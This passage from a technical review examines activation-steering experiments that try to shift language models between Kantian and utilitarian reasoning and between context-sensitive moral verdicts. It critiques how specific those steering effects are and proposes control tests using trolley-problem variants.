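where **s** = (**v**_K + **v**_U)/2 is the shared part and **d** = (**v**_K − **v**_U)/2 is the specific part. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, then

‖**s**‖² = (1 + *c*)/2 and ‖**d**‖² = (1 − *c*)/2.

The cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, an average of about 0.88. At 0.88, the shared part has 94% of the squared length and the specific part has 6%. In two dimensions, the vectors could be

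**v**_K = (0.97, 0.245) and **v**_U = (0.97, −0.245).

Their average is **s** = (0.97, 0) and half their difference is **d** = (0, 0.245). The squared length of **d** is 0.245² ≈ 0.06.

Suppose increasing the first number makes a reply more like an exercise in applied ethics, and the second number makes it more Kantian when positive and more utilitarian when negative. Adding the Kantian vector at a strength of 3 moves the hidden state by 2.91 towards ethics in general and by 0.74 towards Kant. Adding the utilitarian vector at the same strength also moves it by 2.91 towards ethics, but by 0.74 towards utilitarianism. So although the specific share is only 6% of the squared length, each vector moves the state about a quarter as far along **d** as adding **d** alone at the same strength would.

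Xu and Sun think the shared part is mainly a request to apply some framework. It is closer to the direction for an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework than to the direction for a filler paragraph as long as the definitions. Virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement share it too. It isn't specific to ethics, since the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective has a cosine of about 0.7 with it.

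The obvious remedy is to steer along **d** alone. At its natural length, **d** was about a tenth as selective as an instruction, no better than a random direction of the same length as the framework vectors. Steering more strongly raised this to between a quarter and four-tenths before the replies lost too much coherence or accuracy, compared with at most an eighth for random directions. The models therefore have a direction that partly separates the frameworks, but steering along it is much less effective than giving an instruction.

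Another experiment suggests why. Xu and Sun replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer with its state under a framework instruction. The probabilities for the reply's first token then exactly matched those under the instruction, but the reply as a whole showed at most a tenth of the instruction's selectivity. Normally, the model's attention heads can keep drawing on the instruction's tokens as it writes, but replacing one token's hidden states doesn't supply those tokens. The replacement could therefore change a one-word trolley verdict without changing the reasons that follow it.

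### Optimism and pessimism as a control

The test would be uninformative if no pair of steering vectors could pass it, so Xu and Sun also built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone in the same way. The cosines between them were only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part would make up about 25% to 40% of the squared length if the vectors were equally long. The table gives the specificity of both pairs, with the vectors at twice their natural length.

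| Model | Kantian and utilitarian vectors | Optimistic and pessimistic vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors passed the margin of 0.083 in all three models, and each moved replies towards its own tone, so the test can detect a specific effect when there is one. The framework vectors passed the margin in OLMo, but both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector by more, and the quality of the replies fell below the researchers' limits.

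*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a similar contrast on medical questions between a direction for refusing to answer and one that marks a type of failure. The refusal direction had almost nothing in common with the failure directions, and adding it raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50. The failure direction shared 79% to 88% of its variance with computation the task requires, and steering with it did not correct the model's answers.

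### Where the two papers conflict

Xu and Sun object that Shi credits the effect on verdicts to the framing without using a competing framing as a control. But their results don't directly refute Shi's. Shi's direction separates two framings, so it is more like the specific part **d** than a vector from a neutral instruction to a framework. Shi also measured the probability of a one-word verdict, while Xu and Sun scored the reasons in a full reply and did not test which verdict the reply reached when the frameworks conflict.

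Shi takes the flipped moral answers as evidence that the direction acts specifically on framing, but Xu and Sun's results make it more likely that such an effect comes from something the framings share or from a general push on the answers.

Other studies give mixed evidence. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports on 13 open models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but the directions had largely interchangeable effects, which supports Xu and Sun. Yuan and colleagues report much better control, using a direction between the two frameworks. They measured control by whether "utilitarianism" or "deontology" was the more probable continuation of "From a". In Llama 2 7B, blocking one framework's pathway raised the utilitarian share from 62% to 84%, and blocking the other's lowered it to 20%. In another model, Vicuna, the setting meant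 to favor utilitarianism lowered its share from 81% to 61%.

Yuan and colleagues chose which neurons to block partly by how well each neuron's vector matched the output vectors for those same framework words. Their measure may therefore show control over which theory the model names more than control over how it reasons, although they also report human evaluations that support the method.

A larger set of conflict pairs could be used to test Shi's interpretation against a general push toward "acceptable". The rule should permit the act in half of the pairs and forbid it in the other half. A direction that makes the model judge by rules should make "acceptable" more likely in the first half and less likely in the second, whereas a general push should make it more likely in both. Researchers should compare changes in log-odds rather than count flips, because a direction can shift a confident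 answer without flipping it. They should also try adding a vector for plain approval, built without any mention of rules or outcomes. If that vector corrected as many rule-framed answers as Shi's direction did, there would be little reason to call Shi's direction a representation of framing.

### Steering the effect of context

A direction might instead control how much weight a detail of the case carries. Sauter and Schirmer started from dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added one of three kinds of detail: the good consequences of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship, such as the hostages being the agent's family. The available actions stayed the same.

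Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequences had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people, closeness had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3). The researchers did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the models' shift may be a response to any extra text that favors one option.

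They then steered Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of detail, the steering vector is

**s** = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(**h**ᵢ′ − **h**ᵢ) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where **h**ᵢ and **h**ᵢ′ are the hidden states for dilemma *i* without and with the detail. The weight *w*ᵢ is the amount by which the detail raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it didn't raise it. After adding α**s**, the researchers rescaled the hidden state to its original length.

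They tested strengths from −5 to 5 on 32 new dilemmas and fitted a straight line to the results. The table gives the line's values in percentage points. The first three columns of figures compare the dilemma that includes the detail to the unsteered dilemma that omits it.

| Detail | Shift at −5 | Shift with no steering | Shift at 5 | Change per unit of strength, detail present | Change per unit of strength, detail absent |
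|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | −2.1 | 8.9 | 19.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Emotion | −10.6 | 2.4 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Closeness | −2.7 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Steering clearly changed the model's choices, and it lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. At a strength of −5, the model given the emotional detail was about 11 points less willing to break the rule than it had been without the detail. A model that had only become insensitive to emotion would have shown no shift, so this result does not fit Sauter and Schirmer's conclusion that they can turn the model's sensitivity to context up or down.

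The vectors also worked about as well on dilemmas that lacked the detail. The researchers present this as simulating the missing context, but a general push towards breaking the rule would have the same effect. Their weighting makes such a push likely, because it favors the dilemmas in which the model moved furthest towards breaking the rule. A bias towards one answer letter is a less likely explanation, since the main evaluation used several question formats and both orders of the options.

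The competing-target test would be easy to apply here. If the emotion vector changed choices in the closeness dilemmas as much as the closeness vector did, neither vector would be specific to its kind of detail.

### A steering test for a trolley verdict

To test steering on the lever case, researchers would need a vector for the competing verdict. They could instruct a model to defend sacrificing one person to save more, and then to defend refusing, on the same set of dilemmas without trolleys. They could build a vector from each instruction, add each one separately to the model's activations on the lever prompt, and compare the log-odds of diverting. They could also use the instructions alone to check that the verdict can move in both directions. If both vectors made diverting more likely by the same amount, their effect would not be specific to the verdict each was built to favor.

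Researchers would again need versions in which "yes" means doing nothing, and a reversed case in which the trolley is heading for the one person and pulling the lever would kill five. Rewording can change both a model's answers and how easy it is to steer, as happened with Llama 3.3 70B in *Do No Harm? Navigating and Nudging AI Moral Choices*.

Finally, the researchers should add the same vectors while the model makes unrelated choices, such as whether to open a window. This would reveal whether a vector just makes the model say "yes" to everything.

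The table illustrates how four kinds of direction would change the probability of "yes" in an ideal case. It does not report published results.

| What the direction does | Lever: pull it? | Lever: leave it alone? | Trolley heading for the one: send it towards five? | Footbridge: push? | Open a window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the word "yes" | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Favors acting | Up | Down | Up | Up | Up |
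| Favors saving more lives | Up | Down | Down | Up | No change |
| Opposes using a death as a means | No change | No change | No change | Down | No change |

No single row gives the conventional answers in both cases. A model that started out undecided would need a shift towards saving lives in the lever case and a stronger shift against using a death as a means in the footbridge case. A vector that raised the conventional answer in both cases would have to raise "yes" for pulling the lever and lower it for pushing the man, and it might do so by responding to the words "lever" and "push". Testing the vector on the floodwater version would help to rule that out, as would testing it on a footbridge case in which the agent opens a trapdoor under the man instead of pushing him.

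Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer to the lever case, so researchers would again need log-odds to see small effects. They would also need some cases where the two answers are about equally likely. They should collect the verdict both as a single word and at the end of a full reply, because when Xu and Sun replaced the last prompt token, they reproduced the first-word probabilities that an instruction produces but not the reasoning.
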